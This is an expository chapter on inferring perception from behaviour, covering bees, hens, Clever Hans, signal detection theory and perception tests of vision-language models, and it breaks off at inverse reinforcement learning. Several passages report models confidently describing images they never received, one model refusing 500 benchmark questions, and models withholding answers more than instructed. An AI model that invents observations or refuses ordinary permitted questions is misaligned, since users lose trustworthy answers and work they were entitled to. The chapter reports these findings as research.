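The bees must therefore have used something other than brightness. The signal from a light-sensitive cell depends on how much light the cell absorbs, so a dim light that it absorbs well can have the same effect as a bright light that it absorbs badly. An eye with only one type of receptor would respond to the blue card just as it does to some shade of grey between black and white, so a bee that picks blue out of the whole series must have at least two types.

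The argument works only if the greys are close together. If neighbouring shades differed by more than the smallest step in brightness a bee can detect, a colour's brightness could fall between them, and a colour-blind bee could pick it out. For a colour-blind bee to succeed with 30 shades and many different colours, this would have to happen repeatedly. The cards need not look grey to a bee. Bees see ultraviolet, and two cards that look alike to us may reflect different amounts of it, but a bee with one type of receptor would still find a match for the colour in any series that ran smoothly from dark to light.

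Von Frisch tried 16 coloured cards, from violet to red and purple, and the method worked for most of them, but the bees confused red with black. Such a failure is usually weak evidence that an animal can't see a difference. *Long Term Effects of Aversive Reinforcement on Colour Discrimination Learning* notes that a lack of motivation can mask what an animal's visual system is able to do. Here the bees had the same reason to find red as to find blue, so a lack of motivation probably doesn't explain the confusion.

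Four years earlier, the American zoologist Charles Henry Turner had trained bees to visit red cones and boxes baited with honey. The bees kept choosing red when he offered blue or green ones without honey. Giurfa and colleagues think that the bees probably could not see his red as a colour and may have learned to look for something dark. Red was an unlucky choice, but it is a natural one for a human, and Turner could not have known about the problem.

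*How Bees Discriminate a Pattern of Two Colours from Its Mirror Image* revives an objection to von Frisch's conclusion. His contemporary Hess found that bees trained to yellow could not distinguish it from other colours. Even if Hess was right, telling one colour from another is a different ability from telling a colour from grey. Experimenters now test the two separately. In *Dim-light colour vision in the facultatively nocturnal Asian giant honeybee, Apis dorsata*, for example, bees had to find the trained colour among greys in one test and among other colours in another.

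### Sensitivity and criterion

Near the limit of what an agent can detect, it gets some trials right and others wrong, and its accuracy becomes a poor guide to what it perceives. Suppose an experimenter plays a faint tone on half the trials and nothing on the rest, and asks after each one whether there was a tone. A yes to a tone is a hit, and a yes to silence is a false alarm. One observer has a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16, and so is right 84% of the time. Another has a hit rate of 0.50 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02, and is right 74% of the time. The second observer may hear the tone about as well as the first but be less willing to say yes when unsure.

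Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, separates two things that accuracy mixes together. *Sensitivity* is how well an observer separates signal from noise, and the *criterion* is how much evidence it demands before it reports a signal. The theory assumes that every trial produces some amount of evidence inside the observer. In the standard version, which *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) applies to a memory test, the evidence follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curve has its centre at $d'/2$ when there is a signal and at $-d'/2$ when there is not. The observer says yes whenever the evidence exceeds $c$, so

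$$\text{hits} = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right), \qquad \text{false alarms} = \Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. Write $z$ for the inverse of $\Phi$, so that $z(0.50) = 0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. Then $z(\text{hits}) = d'/2 - c$ and $z(\text{false alarms}) = -d'/2 - c$. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the sensitivity, and adding them gives the criterion:

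$$d' = z(\text{hits}) - z(\text{false alarms}), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(\text{hits}) + z(\text{false alarms})\big].$$

| | Hits | False alarms | $d'$ | $c$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First observer | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.99 | 0.00 | 84% |
| Second observer | 0.50 | 0.02 | 2.05 | 1.03 | 74% |

The two observers hear about equally well, but the second misses half the tones because it says yes only when it is nearly sure. If the experimenter played a tone on one trial in ten instead of one in two, the second observer would score higher, with 93% correct to the first's 84%, though neither one's hearing would have changed.

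Any two rates (short of 0 and 1) yield some value of $d'$ and some value of $c$, so a single pair cannot show whether the assumptions hold. The usual check is to collect several pairs, either by rewarding the observer for more or less caution or by sorting its answers by confidence, and to plot $z(\text{hits})$ against $z(\text{false alarms})$. If signal and noise produce equally variable evidence, the points lie on a line with slope 1. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, made such plots for three small language models that answered factual questions. The "signal" was a correct answer, the "noise" was an incorrect one, and the evidence was the probability the model had assigned to its own words. The slopes ran from 0.52 to 0.84. With a slope of 0.6, the formula could give the same observer a $d'$ of 1.6 at a false-alarm rate of 0.16 and 2.0 at a rate of 0.02, so an observer that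 had only become more cautious would seem to have become more sensitive.

Perfect scores cause trouble too, since $z(1)$ is infinite. A common correction adds half a hit to the hits and one trial to the trials. An observer with 20 hits out of 20 then has a $z(\text{hits})$ of 1.98, and one with 200 out of 200 has 2.81, so a perfect observer scores higher in a longer experiment. Near-perfect scores limit the conclusions in a case reported by *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), where language models had to judge whether they had produced a pair of words themselves or received it from outside. They recognised almost all of their own pairs, so the differences in $d'$ between models reflected only how often each model wrongly claimed an outside pair as its own.

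Experimenters can largely keep the criterion out of the measurement by presenting signal and noise together and asking which is which. An observer with no preference for either position picks the one with more evidence. The difference in evidence has a mean of $d'$ and, because both amounts vary, a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the observer is right with probability $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$. For a $d'$ of 2, that is 92%. The same observer can reach at most 84% when judging one stimulus at a time, if signals and noise are equally common.

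### What a discrimination implies about the inside of an agent

In 1960 the physiologist Giles Brindley stated the rule that if two stimuli produce identical signals from the sense organs to the brain, the subject cannot respond to them differently. The vision scientist Davida Teller set out the rule's contrapositive and converse in *Linking Propositions* (1984). The contrapositive is that reliably different responses imply different internal states, as with the sensors in Ay and Löhr's model. The converse, that identical responses imply identical states, does not follow from Brindley's rule.

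People often rely on the converse all the same, and it has served them well in the study of colour. Write $I(\lambda)$ for the amount of light at wavelength $\lambda$ and $S_i(\lambda)$ for the sensitivity of receptor type $i$. The receptor's signal is

$$r_i = \int S_i(\lambda)\, I(\lambda)\, d\lambda .$$

Two physically different lights will match if they give the same $r_i$ for every type of receptor. With three types there are three equations, which an experimenter can satisfy by adjusting the strengths of three suitably chosen lamps. (For some colours she has to shine one of the lamps onto the light she is trying to match.) With only two lamps she will usually fail. In the nineteenth century, James Clerk Maxwell and others found that people with normal colour vision need three lamps, and inferred that there are three types of receptor. Physiologists first measured the light that single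 human cones absorb in the 1960s, and found three types.

Behavioural tests also predicted the colour receptors of bees. In the 1950s Karl Daumer trained bees individually and tested them with mixtures of pure lights. The bees could not tell certain mixtures of two lights from a single light of intermediate wavelength. Daumer concluded that they have three primary colours, one each in the short, middle and long parts of their spectrum. As Hempel de Ibarra and colleagues recount, physiologists later recorded from inside single receptor cells and found three types, most sensitive at 344, 436 and 544 nanometres. All three values lie within the ranges that Daumer had worked out from behaviour.

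The evidence for at least three types of receptor is stronger than the evidence for only three. There must be at least three because the subject can tell even the best two-lamp mixture from the target. Three lamps are enough for a match, which suggests that there are no more than three types, but this assumes that lights the subject can't tell apart produce the same response in every receptor. A fourth type might respond differently to them without affecting the match. People do have a fourth type, the rods, which serve vision in dim light and contribute little to matches made in bright light.

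Counting an animal's types of colour receptor can lead an observer to overestimate how finely it distinguishes colours. Mantis shrimps, which are marine crustaceans, have 12 types, compared with two to four in most animals, according to *Colour vision in stomatopod crustaceans*. Yet Hanne Thoen and colleagues reported in 2014 that mantis shrimps trained to choose between wavelengths for a reward did poorly when the wavelengths were close together. An observer who saw only these choices would not guess that the animals had 12 types of receptor.

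It is unclear what the extra receptors are for. *Behavioural evidence of spectral opponent processing in the visual system* argues that mantis shrimps do compare signals from different receptors, but notes that having more than four types adds little to discrimination. Thoen also co-wrote *Evolution of neural computations* (Zaidi, Marshall and colleagues, 2014), a short abstract that describes mantis shrimp colour vision as "good" and suggests that the animals decode colour at an early stage of processing. The two descriptions are compatible if mantis shrimps recognise broad bands of colour efficiently but are bad at comparing neighbouring shades.

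### Flicker in hens

Flicker allows a more direct comparison between behaviour and physiology, because researchers can express both in the same units. A lamp that flashes fast enough looks steady, and the rate at which it starts to look steady is called the flicker fusion frequency. Experimenters measure this in a bird by rewarding it for telling a flickering light from a steady one, and raising the flicker rate until its choices fall towards chance. They measure the corresponding limit in the eye by recording the retina's electrical response and raising the rate until the response no longer follows the flashes.

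*The flicker fusion frequency of budgerigars (Melopsittacus undulatus) revisited* cites an experiment in which 15 chickens could tell flickering from steady light up to an average of 87 flashes a second, and the best bird up to 100. *Do flickering LED lights reduce productivity of layer pullets and hens?* gives a range of 90 to 105 for laying hens across several studies, and reports that the hen's retina responds to flicker at up to 119. Between the behavioural and retinal limits, the eye sends different signals for flickering and steady light, but the trained bird treats them alike, probably because later stages of the visual system smooth the flicker out.

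The paper on LED lights goes too far in describing the retina's response above 105 flashes a second as "unconscious perception", since an electrical signal in the eye is not perception unless the bird uses it. Some evidence suggests that birds do react to flicker rates near their limit. According to *Welfare assessment of turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo gallopavo) on farm*, chickens bred for meat moved less under lamps flickering 100 times a second than under lamps flickering 26,000 times a second. The slower rate is above the average limit for the 15 trained chickens. The birds and lamps were different, so the comparison is loose, but an untrained reaction can in principle reveal a difference that a choice test misses.

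*Potential Biological and Ecological Effects of Flickering Artificial Light* assembled 93 flicker measurements for 81 species, of which 74 came from retinal recordings and only 19 from behavioural tests. If other animals are like hens, most of these figures somewhat overstate what the animal can act on.

A behavioural threshold is also not a sharp cutoff. In a flicker test with pigeons, *Symmetry recognition by pigeons* sets the threshold at the flash rate where the birds chose correctly 75% of the time, which was 73 flashes a second for green light. Their performance declined gradually over a range 30 to 40 flashes a second wide, so they still did better than chance at rates somewhat above the threshold. The threshold also rises with the brightness of the lamp.

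### When the observer is a model

Researchers can run the same kinds of test on language models that accept images. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, gave four such models forced-choice tasks. In the contrast task, a model saw two patches of visual noise side by side and had to say which had the higher contrast. In the size task, it saw one circle above another and had to say which was larger. In the shape task, it saw a figure somewhere between a square and a circle and had to say whether it was angular or round.

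Two of the models were Gemma 3 12B and its successor Gemma 4 12B, both from Google. Each did 63,500 contrast trials, and they were right 90% and 95.5% of the time. Such percentages depend on how many hard trials the experimenter includes, so Kumaran and colleagues also fitted a curve to the choices. If $\Delta$ is the contrast of the right patch minus that of the left, the probability of choosing the right patch is

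$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\Delta - \Delta_0)}} .$$

$k$ measures how steeply the choices change as the difference grows, and $\Delta_0$ is the difference at which the model picks each side half the time. They correspond roughly to sensitivity and criterion. Gemma 3 went from choosing the right-hand side on 25% of trials to 75% over a contrast range of 0.099, with $\Delta_0$ at 0.010. For Gemma 4, the range was only 0.038, but $\Delta_0$ was −0.043. Gemma 4 is therefore much more sensitive to contrast but also leans more strongly to one side. Comparing their accuracy would show that Gemma 4 is better without separating these two effects.

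**Bias towards a position or an answer.** The size task shows how much such a bias can distort results. When the circles were equal, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, chose the lower one only about 12.5% of the time. The lower circle's radius had to be nearly 6% larger before the model chose it as often as the upper one. Gemma 4 was right on 50.9% of size trials, and Kumaran and colleagues left it out of the analysis because a response bias dominated its answers. A model that always answers "above" will score about 50% however well it registers size, so Gemma 4's score doesn't show that it cannot tell which circle is larger.

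In the contrast task, the models answered with the letters M and V, and the experimenters swapped the letters' meanings on half the trials so that a preference for one letter could not look like a preference for one side. In the size task, the models answered "above" or "below", and the meanings of these words stayed fixed, so nobody can tell from those results whether Qwen avoids the lower position or the word "below".

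**Yes-or-no questions.** Forced choices are still better than asking a model whether it sees something. Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, showed models noise patterns at 160 levels of contrast and asked, in 25 different wordings, whether there was a pattern. They defined the threshold as the contrast at which a model said yes half the time, and found that it depended heavily on the wording. But a change of wording might make a model readier to say yes without changing what it detects. The curve they fitted fixes the probability of a yes at zero when the contrast is zero, so it cannot account for false alarms or separate sensitivity to contrast from readiness to say yes. A threshold that stayed the same across wordings would not show good vision either, because a model that always said yes would also give the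 same result for every wording.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether a model would decline to answer appropriately. They showed Qwen its own answers to the contrast task and told it to withhold any that it thought had less than a 60% chance of being right. It withheld 87.7% of them, and 91.2% of the withheld answers were correct. The researchers call this policy near-optimal because the model withheld the answers it favoured least strongly, but it was far more cautious than the instruction required. They had chosen the 60% threshold because looser instructions made the model commit to nearly everything and stricter ones made it withhold nearly everything. A model that declines to answer may well have detected the difference.

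**Randomness.** A person who sees the same faint stimulus twice may answer differently, because the nervous system is noisy. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and in principle the same input always gives the same scores. The variation in its answers comes from the sampling step afterwards. If $L$ is the score for answer A minus the score for answer B, and these are the only two answers, the model gives answer A with probability

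$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-L/T}},$$

where the temperature $T$ is a setting that the operator chooses. Imagine a model with an $L$ of 0.5 whenever A is correct and −0.5 whenever B is correct. At a temperature near zero it is always right. At a temperature of 1 it is right 62% of the time. An experimenter who did not know the setting could mistake an excellent observer for a poor one.

Psychologists use rewards to shift a human subject's criterion. Cacioli tested whether temperature could do the same for language models, using seven temperatures over 168,000 trials, and found that it changed sensitivity as well as the criterion. As temperature rose, one model's accuracy fell from 59% to 34%, while the probabilities it assigned to its answers became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Temperature affects which answer the model writes, and therefore which answer its confidence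 is about.

With sampling switched off, a model gives the same answer every time it is asked about the same image, so Kumaran and colleagues generated many images with the same difference in contrast and fresh random noise in each. A 75% threshold therefore means something different for a model than for a human. A human observer who is right 75% of the time at some contrast may be right about a given image on one occasion and wrong on the next, whereas a model without sampling is always right about three-quarters of the images and always wrong about the rest. The linking rules also become almost too easy to apply, because changing a single pixel will usually alter the scores in some distant decimal place. It is more useful to test whether the scores follow the property that the experimenter varied, and Kumaran and colleagues found that on average they did.

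Models that write out their reasoning first complicate this further, because the sampled reasoning becomes part of the input for the answer. When Kumaran and colleagues tested one such model, Gemini Flash 3, its scores became extreme once it had stated its answer, so they cut its reasoning off at 90% of its length and read the scores at that point. Customers who cannot see scores can still estimate $L$ for a model that answers directly, by asking the same question many times at a known temperature and counting how often it gives each answer.

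Trials are not independent if a test runs as one long conversation, because each answer becomes part of the input for the next. A model may then repeat or alternate its answers for reasons unrelated to the stimulus. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* compared separate trials with chained ones. Gemma 3 27B made almost no errors when the trials were separate and labelled more of the supplied word pairs as its own when they were chained, while Llama 3.3 70B did the reverse. Starting a new conversation for every trial removes this problem, provided the test harness carries nothing over.

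Another kind of dependence survives a fresh start. Kumaran and colleagues also asked Qwen which of two cities has more people. They drew 50,000 pairs from 5,000 cities, so each city appeared about 20 times. A model that badly overestimates one city's population will make related mistakes in many of those pairs. If $n$ answers fall into groups of $m$, and answers within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

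$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. For example, 1,000 images with ten wordings each give 10,000 answers, but with a correlation of 0.5 these are worth only about 1,800. It is so cheap to collect answers from a model that the margin of error can look tiny when the number of different images or cities is modest. A fairer margin comes from repeating the analysis on random selections of whole images or whole cities and seeing how much the result moves.

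## Finding which part of the input drives an AI system's response

A forced choice can show that an agent tells two inputs apart, and signal detection theory can measure how well. Neither shows which feature the agent used, because inputs that differ in the feature under test nearly always differ in others too. Experimenters can rule out only the features they think of, as von Frisch did with brightness when he studied bees' choices. The best-known case of a cue that almost nobody had thought of is that of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to small, unintentional movements by his questioners.

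### Clever Hans

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher in Berlin, was showing the public a horse called Hans that answered questions by tapping a hoof. Hans seemed to add, read numerals, know the calendar and pick out the wrong note in a chord. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst began his tests, described in *Clever Hans* (1911), by making sure the questioner did not know the answer.

Pfungst held up cards with numerals. When the questioner knew the number, Hans tapped it correctly in 98% of 42 tests. When nobody present could see the card, Hans was right in 8% of 49 tests. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 out of 31 right. When the men repeated the sums knowing the answers, he got 29 right.

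The answers depended on the questioner, so Pfungst next tested which sense Hans was using. He fitted Hans with blinders and had the questioner stand where the horse could hear but not see him. Hans strained so hard to look that in some tests nobody could tell whether he had seen the questioner. The first blinders were too small, so Pfungst switched to larger ones.

| Blinders | Questioner hidden | Undecided | Questioner visible |
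|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 24% of 25 correct | 72% of 39 | 82% of 44 |
| Large | 6% of 35 correct | 18% of 11 | 89% of 56 |

Hans wore the blinders in every column, so discomfort can't explain his failures. The tests with small blinders show how failing to remove a cue properly can lead to the wrong conclusion. Von Osten counted the undecided tests as ones in which Hans could not see. By that count, Hans was right in about 34 of 64 tests without sight, which would suggest that he didn't need his eyes.

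Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten. A questioner would lean forward slightly to look at the hoof, and Hans would start to tap. At the expected number, the questioner's head would jerk up slightly, and Hans would stop. The questioners did not know they were doing this. Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until 20, and Hans tapped 20. Another 26 such tests went the same way. When Pfungst had questioners stand further and further away, Hans responded accurately up to three and a half metres, got only a third right at four to four and a half metres, and got nothing right beyond that. Von Osten, who did most of the questioning in these distance tests, thought they were about hearing.

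Pfungst's experiments contain three operations that researchers now use on AI systems:

- *Removal* takes a cue away. If the response collapses, the agent needed that cue in that situation. If it survives, the agent may have switched to another one.
- *Conflict* makes two cues call for different responses, as when the spoken number was 13 and the posture meant 20. It shows which cue wins, though the agent may perceive the loser as well.
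- *Variation* changes one cue by degrees and holds the rest fixed, which shows how much of it the agent needs.

Pfungst concluded that Hans could neither read nor count. His results establish the slightly weaker claim that Hans wasn't reading or counting when he answered. A horse with some grasp of number might not use it after years in which watching the questioner had always worked. The experiments also showed that Hans reliably detected head movements that people could not see even when watching closely.

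### Texture against shape

Photographs of elephants show an elephant's outline and also an elephant's skin. A network that learns to label such photographs could use either. Robert Geirhos and colleagues separated the two in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), using a technique that repaints one picture with the surface of another. One of their images has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. They showed such images to people and to networks, and counted how often each answer followed the shape:

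$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers} + \text{texture answers}}.$$

People had a shape bias of about 96%, compared with about 22% for ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues then retrained the network on pictures whose textures they had replaced with those of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. Its shape bias rose to about 81%. The network's original preference for texture had therefore come largely from its training pictures, and the same architecture could learn to prefer shape.

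Relying on texture is a *shortcut*, a rule that works on the available data because two cues occur together there, but fails when they don't. Hans had also learned a shortcut. Ordinary test photographs can't reveal reliance on texture because they come from the same source as the training photographs, so the cues occur together in them too.

Later models rely more on shape. In 2023, researchers at Google reported a shape bias of about 87% for a vision network with 22 billion parameters. Paul Gavrikov and colleagues (2024) tested models that take both images and text, and raised one model's shape bias from 49% to 72% just by rewording the prompt. Its preference depended partly on the prompt, so a single figure for shape bias describes a model under one instruction. A low figure doesn't mean that the model cannot detect shape.

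### Images built to make two models disagree

A researcher has to think of the two cues before running a conflict test. Tal Golan, Prashant Raju and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte avoided this requirement in *Controversial stimuli* (2020), which compared several neural networks to find which best describes how people recognise handwritten digits. People and the networks mostly give the same answers on ordinary digits, so those answers don't show which network is best.

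They therefore had a computer search for images on which two networks disagree. It starts with random noise $x$ and adjusts the pixels to raise, in outline,

$$\min\{\,p_A(3 \mid x),\ p_B(7 \mid x)\,\},$$

where $p_A(3 \mid x)$ is the probability that network A gives to the image being a 3, and $p_B(7 \mid x)$ is the probability that network B gives to its being a 7. Taking the smaller of the two forces the search to satisfy both networks. If it succeeds, A confidently sees a 3 and B confidently sees a 7. At least one of them must then be wrong about what a person will see, and the experimenter finds out by asking people.

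Golan and colleagues did this for digits and for small photographs of objects. The networks that came closest to human judgements had learned what images of each class look like as a whole, not just where to draw the line between classes. None fully accounted for the human judgements.

The method suits black boxes because the search needs access to the inner workings of only the two candidate models. The subject, whether a person or a commercial system, only has to respond to the resulting images. However, the method can only rank the candidates, and even the best one may use quite different features from the subject. The images also tend to look strange, so the top-ranked candidate may be the one that best predicts responses to strange images.

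### How well models read pictures

In *Vision language models are blind* (2024), Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues asked four leading models very easy questions about drawings, such as whether two circles overlap, how many times two lines cross or which letter in a word is circled. The models averaged a little under 60%. Drawings like these are useful for testing perception because they give a model little context to guess from. But "blind" is too strong, because the models did better when the shapes were further apart. Spacing couldn't have affected their answers if they took in nothing from the image.

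The following year Gene Tangtartharakul and Katherine Storrs gave three models 51 tests from six batteries that neuropsychologists use on patients with brain injuries, and compared the scores with those of healthy adults. The models named ordinary objects well, but on many tests of simpler visual abilities they scored low enough to indicate a clinically significant deficit in a person. That pattern can help to locate a patient's injury, but it can't be interpreted the same way in a model, which may recognise a kettle without first working out the lengths and angles that the simpler tests cover.

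All of those models are now old. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 newer models on 522 questions about images and short videos, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why a man has stopped running after a bus. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 44.6%, and twenty human annotators scored 93.1%. Without the images and videos, Astra scored only 6.6%, so its original score did depend on them.

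The way Guo and colleagues chose the questions raises the human figure. Annotators wrote 3,466 questions, and the researchers kept only those for which every reviewer agreed on the answer, which favours questions that people find clear. The gap is far too wide for this to explain all of it.

It is harder to say how much of the gap is perceptual. Guo and colleagues excluded questions that a sharp close-up would settle, because they wanted to test inference from a scene rather than eyesight. Yet when they sorted 8,573 failed answers by cause, they attributed 53% to perception, mostly missed decisive cues or misidentified objects, people or people's roles. They attributed only 5% to reasoning, and most of the rest to failures to infer something the picture doesn't show. A wrong answer about a visible cue can mean that the model never registered the cue or that it registered the cue but gave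 it no weight, and sorting answers by cause does not distinguish between the two.

Some information also never reaches the model. Guo and colleagues sent whole video files to models that accept them and gave the others at most 500 still frames. Anything that happens between frames is outside the Umwelt of a model that receives only stills, however good its vision is.

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, found failures that look more like the cat with elephant skin. They gave 28 models 1,116 questions about laboratory data such as spectra, gels and microscope images. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, answered 54.9% correctly. The typical model's most common fault was reading values off a figure imprecisely, which accounted for about a third of its errors. Han and colleagues attributed another fifth to prior knowledge, meaning that the model gave the familiar answer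 for that kind of figure when this one showed something else. These conflicts arose by accident, though, and nobody varied the figure while keeping the question fixed.

### Questions about pictures that nobody sent

The simplest removal test for a model that takes images is to ask about a picture without including it. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) did this with 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", covering 20 subject areas. They did not mention that the image was missing. A second model judged the replies, and any reply that neither noted the missing image nor expressed uncertainty counted as a "mirage".

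The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. For example, Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. When Asadi and colleagues added a routine instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate for most models rose to between 90% and 100%.

Both a question about "this chest X-ray" and that instruction imply that there is an X-ray. This suggests that the test measures how models respond when the text conflicts with an empty image slot, and the models mostly went with the text. This is a serious fault in a system that handles medical scans, since an upload can fail without anyone noticing. But it doesn't show that the models would ignore an X-ray if they had one.

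Han and colleagues ran the same kind of test on newer models by deleting the images from their laboratory questions. On average, the models pointed out that the image was missing and withheld an answer only 9.2% of the time. Individual models varied enormously:

| Model | Correct with images | Correct without | Noted the missing image and gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.9% | 31.4% | 0.8% |
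| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 37.0% | 12.8% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.6% | 20.9% | 3.0% |

(The 30.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 is a poor guide to its vision, because it refused 500 of the questions and Han and colleagues marked refusals as wrong.)

The prompt told the models to answer, and a guess with a warning attached counted as an answer. The last column therefore mainly measures how ready a model is to withhold an answer, which is closer to criterion than to sensitivity. Withholding answers also lowers the score in the column before it. Astra withheld 536 answers and got about 222 of the other 580 right, or 38%. Argon answered nearly everything and got about 32% right. So Astra's low score without images doesn't mean it is worse at guessing from the text, although it may have chosen the easier questions to answer.

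**How much of a score the text can earn.** Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six standard benchmarks with the images removed. On average the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy. This ratio flatters the text, because a model that picks options at random will also get some right. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) uses a version that subtracts chance:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{accuracy without image} - \text{chance}}{\text{accuracy with image} - \text{chance}}.$$

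On a medical benchmark with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with images and 43.9% without, so it kept 67% of its score when the images were removed. Guessing would earn 20%, and subtracting that from both scores lowers the share to 52.5%. Asadi and colleagues stress that models score more points without the images than the images then add. Here the images added 21.6 points to the 43.9 scored without them, but only 23.9 of those 43.9 points are above chance, so the two amounts are nearly equal after the correction.

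Half is still a lot for a test of vision, and the wording of the questions can account for much of it. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same collection, it beat the leading image models, and it beat radiologists by more than ten points on average. It must have worked out its answers from the text of the questions and answer options. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark, also includes the reverse check, in which the model gets the image and the answer options but no question.

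Even a high score without images shows only that the text was enough to answer the questions. A model given both the question and the X-ray may use both and find that they point to the same answer. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore treats a match between the answers with and without the image as a behavioural proxy, and examines the model's activations for further evidence.

Asadi and colleagues address this by deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without its image. This left 514 of the medical benchmark's 2,000 questions. Three models guessing independently at random would remove about half of the 2,000, since the chance that all three miss a five-option question is $0.8^3$, or 51%. The remaining questions are also ones that are hard in general or whose text tends to mislead. GPT-5.1's score fell from 65.5% to 41.1% on these questions partly because of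 this selection, so the drop overstates how much of the original score came from the text.

**Partial removal.** In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), seven models fell almost to chance on three other benchmarks when the image was removed. When the experimenters instead blacked out part of the image or mixed it with noise, accuracy dropped surprisingly little. They take this as a sign that accuracy is a poor measure of dependence on vision. But blacking out a given share of an image doesn't necessarily remove the same share of the useful information. A person can often recognise a dog from an ear and a paw, so the result needs a human comparison before it counts as evidence against the models. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026), which degrades medical images step by step, similarly cautions that a model that keeps answering may still be using the remaining evidence.

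A plausible wrong image is a harder test than a blank or missing one, which is easy to spot. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) paired each question in turn with its own image, a wrong image of the same kind, an image of another kind and a black rectangle. With ordinary prompts, 14 models had "mirage rates" (the share of all cases in which a model answered when it should have declined) of 57.3% to 75.0%. The highest possible rate is 75%, because a quarter of the cases use the right image. Among only the cases where the model should have declined, the rates run from 76% to 100%.

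*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports a training method that stopped models from answering questions about blank images. Most of the remaining failures were answers to questions paired with the wrong image of the right kind. The retrained models also declined some questions that had a suitable image. A model that simply declined more often would do the same, so the fair measure is how well a model distinguishes questions that have a suitable image from those that don't.

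### Letters and tokens

One limit on what a language model receives from text is known in advance. The model receives each token's number on a fixed list, not the token's letters. If "strawberry" splits into the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", numbered 496, 675 and 15717, nothing in 15717 shows that "berry" contains two r's.

For a few years, language models often answered "two" when asked how many r's there are in "strawberry", although their input carried information about the letters. Different spellings generally give a model different numbers, so "strawbery" reaches it as a different sequence from "strawberry". Letters are therefore not outside a model's Umwelt in the way that ultraviolet is outside ours, since two patches that differ only in ultraviolet have the same effect on our eyes. The model has to learn how the numbers correspond to letters, and it can learn much of this from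 the dictionaries, rhymes, spelling mistakes and spelled-out words in its training text.

A correct answer therefore has several possible sources. The model may have learned which letters each chunk contains. It may have learned that the answer to this particular question, which is common on the internet, is three. It may first write the word out letter by letter, which adds the letters to its input so that it can count them. The harness may let it run a short program to count them. It may also guess correctly, since few words contain any letter more than three times. Pfungst had the same problem with Hans, whose favourite number was 3, and he gave the horse little credit for answering 3 correctly.

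To test whether a model remembers the number of r's in a word or works it out from the spelling, we can choose a word for which the two give different answers. For "strawberrry", with an extra r, the remembered answer is three but the correct count is four. We can also use an invented word, which has no remembered answer. To rule out the possibility that the model counts the letters with a program, the experimenter has to switch off its tools.

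Models that reason in writing before they answer usually count the letters in ordinary words correctly, because they can spell the word out first. But soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, users caught it counting three b's in "blueberry".

An error is no easier to interpret. If a model answers that "strawberry" has two r's, it may lack information about which letters the chunk "berry" contains, or it may have that information and miscount. It may also interpret the question as asking whether to write "bery" or "berry", in which case "two" is correct. Asking the model to spell the word tests the first explanation. Typing the word with spaces, as "s t r a w b e r r y", usually makes each letter a separate chunk. If the model then counts correctly, the difficulty was in getting from chunks to letters. If it still answers "two", tokenisation is probably not the cause.

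## Separating what an agent believes from what it wants

An agent's response depends on what it wants as well as on what it registers, so an observer who sees only the response can mistake one for the other. Suppose an agent chooses between two doors. Door B always opens, and the prize behind it is worth 4 to the agent. The agent takes door B. Here are two explanations:

| Worth of the prize behind A | Agent's belief that A will open | Average worth of choosing A | Choice now | Choice once the agent learns that A always opens |
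|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 3 | B | A |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | B | B |

Watching the agent choose a thousand more times won't help, as long as its beliefs stay the same. Even if it sometimes takes the worse door by mistake, it will do so equally often under both explanations. Any worth and probability whose product is 3 will fit equally well. But the explanations predict different behaviour if someone repairs door A and the agent finds out.

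### Inverse reinforcement learning

In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns to act in ways that earn a high total reward. A reward function gives a number $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an observer uses a model of an agent's environment to look for a reward function that would explain the agent's behaviour.

The observer also has to assume something about how the agent turns rewards into actions. In a common version, the agent favours better actions but sometimes takes worse ones:

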